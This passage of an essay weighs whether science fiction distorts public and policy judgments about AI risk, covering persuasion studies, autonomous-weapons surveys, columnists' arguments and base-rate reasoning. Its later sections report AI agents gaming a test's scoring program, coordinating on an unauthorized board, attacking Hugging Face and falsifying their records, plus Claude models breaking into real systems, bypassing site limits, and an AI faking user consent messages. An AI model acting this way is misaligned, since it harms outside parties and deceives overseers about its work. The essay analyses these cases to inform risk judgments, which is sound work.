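But the effect can reverse. Sherman and colleagues found that imagining a disease can make it seem less likely, depending on how easily people can picture it. In *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals*, Petrova and Cialdini (2005) found that urging people to imagine using a product made them like it less when the advertisement was not vivid or they were poor at forming mental images.

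If the same is true of AI, a voter may raise her estimate of the danger after imagining an army of robots, and lower it after imagining a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal through thousands of ordinary transactions, which gives her little to picture. Neither exercise would give her a good reason to change her estimate.

Imagination can improve people's judgment if they also have the facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research in which Alyssa Sinclair and her colleagues combined the two during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people's perception of the risks improved. Epidemiologists could estimate those risks from infection counts. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI takeover, so an exercise about one could not include them.

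### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call being absorbed in a story "narrative transportation". Absorbed readers focus their attention and feelings on the story's events and become somewhat less detached from them. They are also less inclined to stop and dispute what the story implies, which makes stories useful to anyone trying to persuade people.

Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the influence of a whole film in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 56 people, mostly women in their early twenties, to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an aging jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with his service robot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists investigate a man building a time machine. People who watched *Robot and Frank* came away with a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Those with a clearer idea felt more personally connected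 to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later.

Only the choice of film was random, so the experiment is good evidence that *Robot and Frank* clarified people's idea of a robot and weaker evidence that it made them want one. Still, a story about a machine does not have to make people afraid of machines, and this one seems to have made robots more appealing.

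Science fiction may also have less influence than other stories. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by David Rapp and others in which people read stories, then answered questions about the real world. They relied less on information from fantastical stories than on information from stories with everyday settings. People may keep what they learn from a story about time-traveling robots separate from what they know about the world.

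### "Killer robots"

Two political scientists used the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, to test whether talk of films changes opinions on policy. Activists who want a treaty banning these weapons call them "killer robots", and news articles about the treaty often carry a picture from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons accuse the activists of using Hollywood to frighten people, and both sides assume that the film references sway the public.

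In a study they published in 2018 and summarized in Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, which reminded them of the films before they gave their opinion of the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made a difference.

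Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if the questions about films came first. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and philosophical objections, or doubted that the weapons would work well in battle.

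The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is a correlation. The films may have changed viewers' minds, or people who already distrust powerful machines may enjoy films that reflect that distrust. The effect of question order is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the order. It suggests that reminding devoted viewers of films can strengthen their opposition. But relying on an effect that appears only in a small part of a sample is risky, because a researcher who checks enough subgroups will find one by chance.

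Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans' opposition probably comes from legitimate fears about the weapons. Their survey is good evidence against the simplest charge, that activists frighten the public by saying "killer robots". It can't rule out a small effect, since a comparison between two groups of 500 can easily miss a difference of five percentage points. It also couldn't test how seeing *The Terminator* for the first time affected people. If the film made everyone a little more afraid of armed machines in 1984, a reminder decades later might not increase that fear.

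Carpenter's earlier *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on her interviews with leaders of the campaign for a ban and on her attendance at its main events. She did this work because scholars of international relations often asserted that popular culture affects global policy but rarely gathered evidence to check. Some campaigners saw films as an opportunity. In February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* was in theaters, the campaign's website ran an article by Mary Wareham titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Such interviews can show how activists use a film, but not how the treaty talks would have gone without it.

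A phrase can be worth using even if it changes nobody's opinion. "Killer robots" may get people to read an article they would otherwise have skipped, much as zombies drew readers to the CDC's advice about hurricanes. Activists may also have little choice about the images used in coverage of their work. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the group began, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it."

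### What viewers imagine and what they expect

In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing ways to upload human minds to computers and to make other planets habitable, even though both often go horribly wrong on screen. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether the films increased support or attracted people who were already supportive. If films do influence viewers, even a frightening one may build some support for the technology it depicts.

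Interviews can explore how people use the stories they know. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. They spoke to half in 2021–2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–2025. They first asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

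The 60 students Vicsek and Pinter questioned came up with bad futures easily, often taking them straight from films. Asked for a negative future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it themselves. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The students' good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes.

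However, most of the students did not expect the bad futures to happen as the films show them. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest typically said it exaggerates a real problem. Many thought something like a robot uprising might be possible in 100 or 200 years. A few disliked the films' negativity so much that they had become more optimistic about AI.

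These students could easily imagine a war with robots but did not expect one, so they were not judging probability only by what comes easily to mind. They discounted the films because they knew why studios make them. One student said a film needs "some kind of sensation or conflict or struggle." A film can therefore make a danger easy to imagine without making people think it is close. A legislator who expects machines to rebel in 2175 has no reason to set aside money for that risk in next year's budget.

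The students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT. Some thought these tools made the films look exaggerated, and others wondered what might come next if a machine could already hold a conversation. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, so some of the change may be due to differences between the groups, and sixty students in one city cannot represent the public. Their answers mainly suggest that counting references to *The Terminator* is an unreliable way to measure fear of AI.

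### A story about your own life

Viewers of a film about a distant war can think that it has nothing to do with them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes that harder. A participant fills in a form about their life. The system uses a language model to write the opening of a story about an event that disrupts that life, and plans how the event might affect the participant. The participant then continues the story. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

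The researchers tested the system on two risks that most people have never experienced. In the first experiment's story, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. Co-writing the story took about six minutes in the first experiment and seven in the second.

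Each experiment had two control groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject. In the science funding experiment, the story was about a girl cured of cancer by an experimental therapy, and in the satellite experiment, it was a scenario from a NATO workshop. The other group used the same AI writing tool to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or a world where sounds turn into colors. These comparisons show whether the personal story worked better than an ordinary one, and whether it worked better than just using the tool for a few minutes.

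The researchers measured how close participants felt the issue was to their own lives and how much they supported policies to address it. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Experiment | Measure | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with co-writing an unrelated story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
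| Science funding | Support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) | Closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.67 means the average person who wrote about a satellite attack supported cybersecurity more strongly than about 75% of those who wrote about celebrities or colors. That is a large effect for seven minutes of writing. A difference of 0.10 puts the average person above only 54% of the comparison group, and the true effect could be zero. Because people were assigned to tasks at random, the tasks caused whatever part of these differences is not due to luck.

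#### Why support rose for satellites and hardly at all for science

Both stories made the issue feel closer by about the same amount, so closeness alone doesn't explain the gap in support. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, people who said they knew little about the subject became more supportive, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, while those who said they knew more hardly changed.

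This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed the questions between experiments. In the first, they measured support by asking how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade and what share of federal spending the National Institutes of Health should get. A story about waiting for a doctor has little to do with the first question. In the second experiment, seven questions covered the importance of satellite cybersecurity, spending on it, and whether the participant would vote against politicians who cut it. Answers to the spending questions alone moved by 0.51 and 0.56 standard deviations.

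It is therefore hard to guess how such a story would affect views on AI risk, which no one in these experiments wrote about. The public hears about AI constantly, which suggests a small effect, but many people know little about particular proposals, such as independent audits of AI companies, and a story might change their views on those more easily.

#### More support without a probability

The questions used to measure closeness or support did not cover how likely a satellite attack was. In the system's scenario the attack had happened, and participants wrote about what came next. They became much more willing to spend money on preventing such an attack, though no one had given them an estimate of its probability.

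Their change of mind can still be reasonable. Many participants said that the story made them notice how much they depended on satellites, for example when paying by card. A person who had underestimated how much damage an attack would do has a good reason to support more spending. But the details were a language model's guesses about each participant's life, and some were wrong. For example, one person's story included a phone call to an aunt who had died.

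The satellite story increased support even though some participants doubted its plot. When the researchers asked what had gone badly, the most common complaint in the satellite experiment was that the story was implausible. One participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment than in the science experiment, yet support rose far more.

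Researchers can give the system any premise, and Ashkinaze and colleagues include one in which gravity stops working. They did not test whether writing that story would increase support for public spending to prepare for a loss of gravity. If it did, that would be a reason to distrust the method rather than to spend the money. Anyone who uses a personal story to argue for spending on AI risk faces a similar problem, because the story would probably persuade people whether or not the danger was real. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their system to make "manufactured risks feel personally relevant".

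A person can also become so interested in their own part in the story that they forget the policy. In the science experiment, some participants said they had concentrated on their medical problem and lost sight of research funding. In the satellite experiment, some complained that the story never explained how better cybersecurity would have prevented the attack, which a legislator would want to know before voting for the money.

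Participants answered the questions immediately after writing, so the effect may have faded within days. They were also volunteers from a website that pays research participants, and perhaps more comfortable with AI than most of the public. Telling a researcher that they would oppose a budget cut also didn't commit them to doing anything about one.

### From stories to government budgets

Most voters and survey participants don't control public spending, so a story's influence on governments is a separate question. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories about AI risk narrow the range of policies that governments consider. They compared three statements of belief, one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible; and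 the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants technology to serve marginalized communities.

Each statement recommends policies that fit its picture of the future. The institute that fears extinction wants strict international controls, while Andreessen regards regulation as the enemy. But Oldenburg and Papyshev did not trace any of the statements to a law or a budget. People's policy views may also shape which story they choose, since someone who already dislikes regulation has a reason to prefer a story in which regulators are the villains.

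To credit a film with a government program, a historian would have to find out what officials did because of the film, what they already knew about the danger, and what the money paid for. In the two examples below, officials or the public clearly connected a film with a military program, but there is no good evidence that either film led to more spending.

#### *Star Wars* and missile defense

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. Critics nicknamed the resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, "Star Wars", after the 1977 film. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) uses the program as an example of how popular culture becomes attached to military technology.

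The danger was real, since the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, but people disagreed about whether the defense would work. Reynolds writes that it seemed impossible with the technology of the time. David Parnas resigned from the program's computing panel in 1985 because he did not think anyone could make its software, which included elements of AI, trustworthy enough.

The United States spent billions of dollars on the research anyway. The nickname may have helped supporters by giving people an exciting picture of weapons in space, or helped critics by making the plan sound childish. It doesn't show that the government would have spent less without the film. The film's space battles also don't resolve Parnas's objection, because the special effects team could create them without software capable of shooting down a real missile.

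So there was excellent evidence for the danger but poor evidence for the proposed defense. The same could be true of a proposal to spend money on AI risk.

#### *The Terminator* at the Pentagon

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what would happen when a machine with AI could kill, how anyone would know what was in its mind, and what America's adversaries would do with such machines. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines make decisions faster than people, even if the decisions are bad.

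Selva and Work both used Terminator to raise a question. Selva's was whether to let a machine kill at all, which could lead to limits on such weapons. Work's was about falling behind a rival, which could just as easily lead to building them. Reynolds worries about the second possibility, because nobody wants to fight a war in which only the other side has such weapons. Activists have used the Terminator films to argue for a ban.

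The United States was competing with China and Russia over military technology, and all three had reasons to want faster weapons, so neither official needed *The Terminator* to know that the problem existed. Reynolds quotes the officials but does not claim that they funded any program because of a film. The Pentagon's AI projects were also quite different from the machines on screen. Project Maven and a system for linking the armed forces' commands were mainly meant to collect and analyze data that people would use to decide whom to attack.

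The comparison with fiction sometimes hindered officials who wanted money. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people who had not used military AI did not believe in it and needed to see it was "real and not just science fiction." He wanted to persuade them by letting them watch it work.

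## The argument that a danger is unlikely because it resembles a film

Shanahan had to deal with a common reaction: people who recognize something from science fiction often assume that it isn't real. When they say that AI risk is "just *The Terminator*", they may have any of three arguments in mind:

- Machines turn on people in fiction, so real machines will not.
- People believe in the danger because of films, so their belief is unjustified.
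- Most things found only in science fiction never happen, so this one probably won't.

### Appearing in a film does not make a danger unreal

The behavior of machines in fiction does not show that real machines are harmless. Novelists also write about floods and wars, which do happen. An event does not become less likely because a story described something similar. In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man discovers a machine that draws well, enters one of its drawings in a competition as the work of a nephew, and wins. In 2022 a picture made with the AI program Midjourney won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair, and the judges did not realize that a machine had produced it.

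Hardly anyone would defend the argument in this bare form, but some columnists come close. In *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), Rich Lowry calls an AI apocalypse implausible partly because people have seen how *The Terminator* ends and so are unlikely to put an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons. This reasoning has some merit, because it treats the film as a warning, and a warning can prevent what it describes. But this warning would block only one route to disaster, and only if the people in charge of the weapons heeded it. Lowry also assumes that AI systems will have only the powers people choose to give them. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, without anyone's permission.

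Lowry also gives a reason for doubting the danger that does not depend on films. He describes ChatGPT as a faster Google that makes a lot of mistakes, and finds it hard to imagine such a thing destroying humanity. But a system that gets sums wrong may still be good at breaking into computers.

### Beliefs that come from films

The argument that people got their belief from films is more respectable, because it concerns their reasons rather than the machines. If a man fears a gas leak only because he dreamed of one, he has no good reason to call the gas company. But his pipes may still be leaking, and a neighbor who smells gas does have a good reason to call. To use this argument against everyone who worries about AI, a skeptic would have to show that they all rely only on films.

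One law article applies the argument to policy. It notes that films and television series have for decades shown computers, robots and androids rebelling or breaking down and killing people, and it draws on social science research to argue that such stories give audiences a negative view of AI. It then criticizes three proposals: a pause by the industry, a moratorium imposed by law, and a federal agency to license advanced AI. It argues that a pause or moratorium might be hard to end because people tend to prefer the status quo, and that licensing might slow innovation and make companies less competitive. The article concludes that policymakers should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before deciding.

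The objections to a pause and to licensing would be just as strong without films about robots. The advice to correct for science fiction is harder to follow, because legislators would need to know how far films have moved people's opinions, and in which direction. Young and Carpenter found that reminding Americans of science fiction had no significant effect on opinion across their whole sample, and *Robot and Frank* seems to have made robots more appealing.

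Even a legislator who knew how much films influence beliefs about AI risk could correct only for that influence. Suppose a voter puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but would have said 4% if she had never seen a film about AI. Correcting for the films would lower her estimate to 4%, not to zero. A researcher who arrived at 10% by testing models should not change his estimate.

Some skeptics think films are no longer the main source of the fear. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, traces today's fear to several episodes in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and went on hacking sprees. He thinks people are drawing the wrong conclusion from those episodes. That dispute is about what real events show, so pointing out that *The Terminator* is fiction can't settle it.

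People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake, judging skeptics' objections by who makes them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) collects insults that critics have aimed at his field, including "Terminator-like fantasies". It then attributes much of the skepticism to ignorance, wishful thinking and financial interest, and compares it to climate change denial. A researcher whose salary depends on AI has a motive to play down its dangers, but he may still be right about them. The paper is more useful where it sorts the skeptics' objections into six categories, because readers can then judge an objection such as "we can always just turn it off" on its merits.

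### How often science fiction comes true

The third and best argument came up in an online discussion that began with a complaint about people who want society to focus on the present harms of AI because the future ones are "sci-fi". The writer replied that the present harms are sci-fi too. In a 1953 comic, robots discriminate against one another by the color of their casing. In Isaac Asimov's 1958 story "All the Troubles of the World", a computer predicts a murder, and officials put a man under house arrest for a crime he knows nothing about. The writer accused the critics of an isolated demand for rigor, holding only the claims they dislike to a strict standard.

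A commenter thought this misunderstood the skeptics, and took them to mean that there is no clear sign of an AI catastrophe and no obvious way for one to happen using only what people understand and have verified. Other inventions now found only in science fiction, such as nanotechnology or a "backdoor" into the human mind, would have to become real first. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe is close has therefore probably taken science fiction as a guide to the future. The few stories that came true do little to weaken this argument, since faster-than-light spaceships, teleportation and antigravity still show no sign of arriving. The original writer accepted that being found only in science fiction counts somewhat against an idea, and objected only to people who dismiss the whole danger on that ground.

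A base rate is how often something happens among similar cases. If 5 in every 100 ideas found only in science fiction come true within 50 years, someone who knows nothing else about such an idea should give it a 5% chance. To raise that to 50%, they would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if the idea will come true as if it won't.

The 5% is invented, and a real figure would be hard to get. It can't be calculated from the list of stories that came true or the list of inventions that haven't, such as teleporters and antigravity machines, because each list includes only one kind of outcome. Arb Research's scores for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein don't help either, because they exclude the writers' fiction.

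People can also disagree about which cases are similar, so a skeptic and a worrier can each pick the group that gives the answer they want. The estimated chance of AI catastrophe is close to zero if we group it with faster-than-light travel, which conflicts with known physics, but much higher if we group it with accidents involving machines that companies are already building.

It is better to divide the story into parts and judge the likelihood of each one separately. Machines that hold conversations and machines that break into computers without permission were once only science fiction. Both now exist, so the base rate for science fiction no longer applies to them. It may still apply to a machine that kills everyone. Three kinds of evidence could raise the estimated likelihood of such a machine: working examples of the abilities it would need, a route to disaster that requires no undiscovered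 technology, and signs that capable systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

In 2009 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had little evidence of that kind. According to a passage Yampolskiy quotes, it was "skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", including the idea that people might lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. That was a reasonable starting point in 2009, but a panel meeting today would have to consider what AI agents have done since.

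### The columnists of September 2026

Coxon's resignation prompted a wave of columns, many of which mentioned films. Removing those mentions shows how much of each argument depends on them.

#### Steven Greenhut

The title of Steven Greenhut's column for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, sounds dismissive: *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). Greenhut jokes about building a bunker and compares a report on real incidents to the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware, but his argument doesn't depend on either remark. He thinks California's AI laws are so vague that they will mainly produce lawsuits, delay useful products and protect large companies from startups. He also points out that legislators struggle to fix the computer system at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and he sees no way for them to control systems that even their creators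 don't understand.

These are serious objections to regulation, but not reasons to think AI is safe. Greenhut himself found an AI agent creepy. It flattered him, and it refused to correct a false statement about a book even after he told it he had written it. If the creators don't understand their systems, that is a reason to distrust their assurances as well as the regulators' plans, and to pay for research into how the systems work. None of his objections rules out such research.

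Greenhut asked an AI agent how doomsday might come about and got four suggestions: engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, nuclear strikes, and manipulating people into destroying one another. None of these requires nanotechnology, so the commenter's claim that other science fiction would have to come true first may be too strong. But the list came from a language model trained on many disaster stories, so it isn't evidence that any of the four would work.

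#### Philip Ball

The science writer Philip Ball gives the most detailed independent reasons in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's model. Ball objects that the answer required no inside knowledge and that he could have made up the same story himself.

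Ball also relays an argument by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The model's operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball therefore dislikes the phrase "gone rogue", which draws attention away from the company. He also cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who worries that talk of extinction hides present dangers such as fraud and deepfakes.

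Hubinger doesn't explain his number, which is a good reason to give it little weight but doesn't show whether the right number is higher or lower. Mitchell's point is stronger, because it suggests that ordinary security would have prevented the break-in. It is less comforting as a prediction, since one of the world's leading AI companies lacked that security. Stilgoe worries about attention, and researchers could test this by checking whether people who have just read about extinction care less about fraud.

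Films matter more in Ball's later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues there that the AI industry has been "capitalising on a long cultural history" of stories about intelligent machines, and that the public has learned to defer to the people who build them. This may well explain why Coxon's posts got so much attention, but it isn't evidence about whether Coxon was right.

#### Matthew Butterick

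Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, calls the habit of discussing AI through science fiction the "Skynet fallacy". In *Extinction-level capitalism*, he argues that writers design science fiction plots for their effect on an audience, so the plots give people faulty intuitions about AI. He expects most real risks to be slow and boring and to need little new technology. He compares extinction to a lightning strike, and uses cancer as an analogy for the gradual loss of democracy as AI concentrates wealth.

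Butterick's point is close to Bostrom's good-story bias, and it has the same limit: it gives no reason to think a sudden disaster unlikely.

He does not deny the danger either. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he discusses a *New York Times* article that imagined AI systems breaking out of confinement and designing an unstoppable virus. He calls the break-out plausible because it is already happening, and the virus less plausible. He is right to judge them separately, but he dismisses the virus in one short sentence, and a biologist could say much more about whether an AI system could design one.

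Most of the essay is about remedies, and here Butterick doesn't mention films at all. He argues that:

- No country has ever joined a preemptive global ban on a technology like this. The closest precedent is the treaties on nuclear weapons, which followed decades of competition and did not require complete disarmament.
- A country that slowed its own growth would expose itself to domination by another.
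- People can already download models powerful enough to do widespread damage, and a halt to research would not remove them.
- Federal laws against malicious software exist, but the government isn't using them against AI companies.
- A body that investigates AI accidents would have little influence unless another body could impose safety rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

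A supporter of a ban has to answer the first three. The last two are arguments for enforcing the law and regulating more, so a legislator who accepted the whole essay might spend more on AI risk.

### The case for concern without films

The case for concern should pass the same test. Its theoretical part is older than *The Terminator*. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

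The argument for misalignment develops Good's proviso:

1. People cannot state everything they want from a machine, so its aims may differ from theirs.
2. Whatever its aims are, a machine can usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and controls more resources.
3. A machine much more capable than people could get those things even if people tried to stop it.
4. Therefore, such a machine could do people enormous harm without wanting to.

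In Bostrom's well-known illustration, someone asks an advanced AI system to make paperclips, and it wipes out humanity while turning the Earth's resources into paperclips. This story is also invented, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A reader can replace paperclips with almost any other product, or drop the example and dispute the four steps directly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a real case. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, and the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, most of whom bear them no ill will. This shows that a more intelligent species can dominate another, but not that a machine would, since people design machines and evolution had no such control over us.

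Each step is open to dispute. Current models usually seem to recognize what people mean, so nobody has to specify that a paperclip factory should not kill people. A model might also have no lasting aim of its own and stop when its task is over. Nobody has built a machine that is "much more capable than people." The argument includes no date or probability, but it does give researchers a reason to look for systems that keep pursuing a goal in ways they recognize people don't want.

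### What AI agents have done

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, used models' written reasoning to detect cheating in its tests. METR (2025) reported that the models knew the cheating went against users' intentions and did it anyway. A model may therefore understand what people want and still not do it, which weakens the most reassuring objection to the argument for expecting misalignment.

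#### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in began when OpenAI gave a test of hacking skill to tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. An agent with one of these tasks set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and others found it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

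The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the program would also check how they had got the answers. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around the check they expected, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up.

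The agents did this even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Others worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, added in a summary under the same title that the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

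The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI tools they considered often unreliable. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intruders got. Greenblatt also notes that they did not study agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training, which OpenAI says had been happening since May.

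#### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. In each case, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected it by mistake. The model may therefore have thought its targets were simulated. To test how much this mattered, researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked.

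In other ways these cases were milder than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic found that Claude had kept to the exercise it was given, had not worked with other agents and had not tried to hide anything. In some cases it tried to stop the task.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious behavior. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

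#### Counting incidents

The report that reminded Greenhut of Skynet came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. His R Street Institute column quotes the report's count of 1,664 "real-world loss of control incidents in 2026". In one incident, an AI system inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, then told the user that the user had written them.

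This is a large number of incidents, but it is not a rate. The total depends on what the counters include and how many people report what they see, and it will probably rise as more people use agents, even if each agent behaves as well as before. Anthropic's figures could instead make break-ins look too rare. After finding the fourth break-in, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, but in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no chance to break into anything. Estimating how often agents misbehave requires knowing how often they had the opportunity.

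### From break-ins to extinction

These incidents have little in common with Skynet's war. The agents were trying to pass a test, finish an exercise or reach some data, and nothing suggests that any of them hated people or wanted to destroy them. The damage was to computer security, and people could still stop the agents.

The lack of malice counts more against the film than against the argument for misalignment, which never required malice. The agents at OpenAI harmed a company that happened to have something they wanted, as the argument would lead one to expect. The difference in scale is more important, because breaking into one company's computers is far easier than defeating every government and army. An agent that cheats to pass a test may also have no interest in anything after the test. The computer scientist Cal Newport regards the attack as a good example of the harm to expect soon,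 "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

In *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that people can unplug an AI system they don't like, because today's systems need huge amounts of electricity, hardware and maintenance, all of which people provide. Gyges would start to worry about a system that could supply itself with power and spare parts. This is a good argument about present systems, and it doesn't depend on whether the danger resembles *The Terminator*. But people have to notice a problem before they can unplug the system. One of Claude's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, after its first search had missed it. Gyges proposes making companies monitor their systems, as banks and power plants must, so the argument supports spending on monitoring.

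How much the incidents should change an estimate of extinction depends on how likely they would be if AI were never going to threaten humanity. They would still be quite likely. Companies would still reward models for high scores, some models would learn to cheat, and careless engineers would still leave them connected to the internet. Suppose that such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if the danger of extinction is real and a 60% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise the 5% from the science fiction example to about 7%:

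(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.073

The change could be larger or smaller with other numbers, but a skeptic can accept every fact in METR's report and still think extinction is unlikely. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety, because nobody would expect today's systems to cause one even if later systems could.

The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that AI agents will sometimes work together, break rules they understand and attack outsiders to get a better score. Judging that claim doesn't require a base rate, because hundreds of agents did this in July. Researchers don't yet know why, or whether more capable agents will do it more. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what motives led to the worst ones and what training produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers. People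 would have reason to worry less about later systems if a change in training stopped the cheating and it didn't return as models became more capable, but more if it kept returning in forms that were harder to detect.

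## Arguing from what could happen to what should be funded

Someone can accept that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is weak and still want to spend money on preventing one. They may argue that the mere possibility of AI destroying humanity is reason enough to prepare. In this argument, a film is at most where the speaker first came across the possibility, rather than evidence for it.

This is a mere possibility argument, and people on both sides of the AI debate use it. Hansson distinguishes two versions. The negative version is:

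1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, A should not happen.

The positive version is:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should happen.
3. Therefore, A should happen.

If A is developing advanced AI and B is human extinction, the negative version implies that nobody should develop advanced AI. That would justify a ban. A supporter who only wants money for preparation needs the positive version, in which A is the preparation and B is humanity's survival. Its first premise is that the preparation could work, and a film about a robot war cannot establish that. "AI could cure disease, so do not slow it" is also a positive argument, in which A is full-speed development and B is the cures.

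Hansson thinks some arguments of this kind are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but he should obviously put it down.

Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because the devices could turn out to be toxic after years of use. Hansson finds this much less persuasive than the argument against pulling the trigger, since the devices could also cure people better than existing treatments do, while the visitor would give up only a joke by putting the pistol down.

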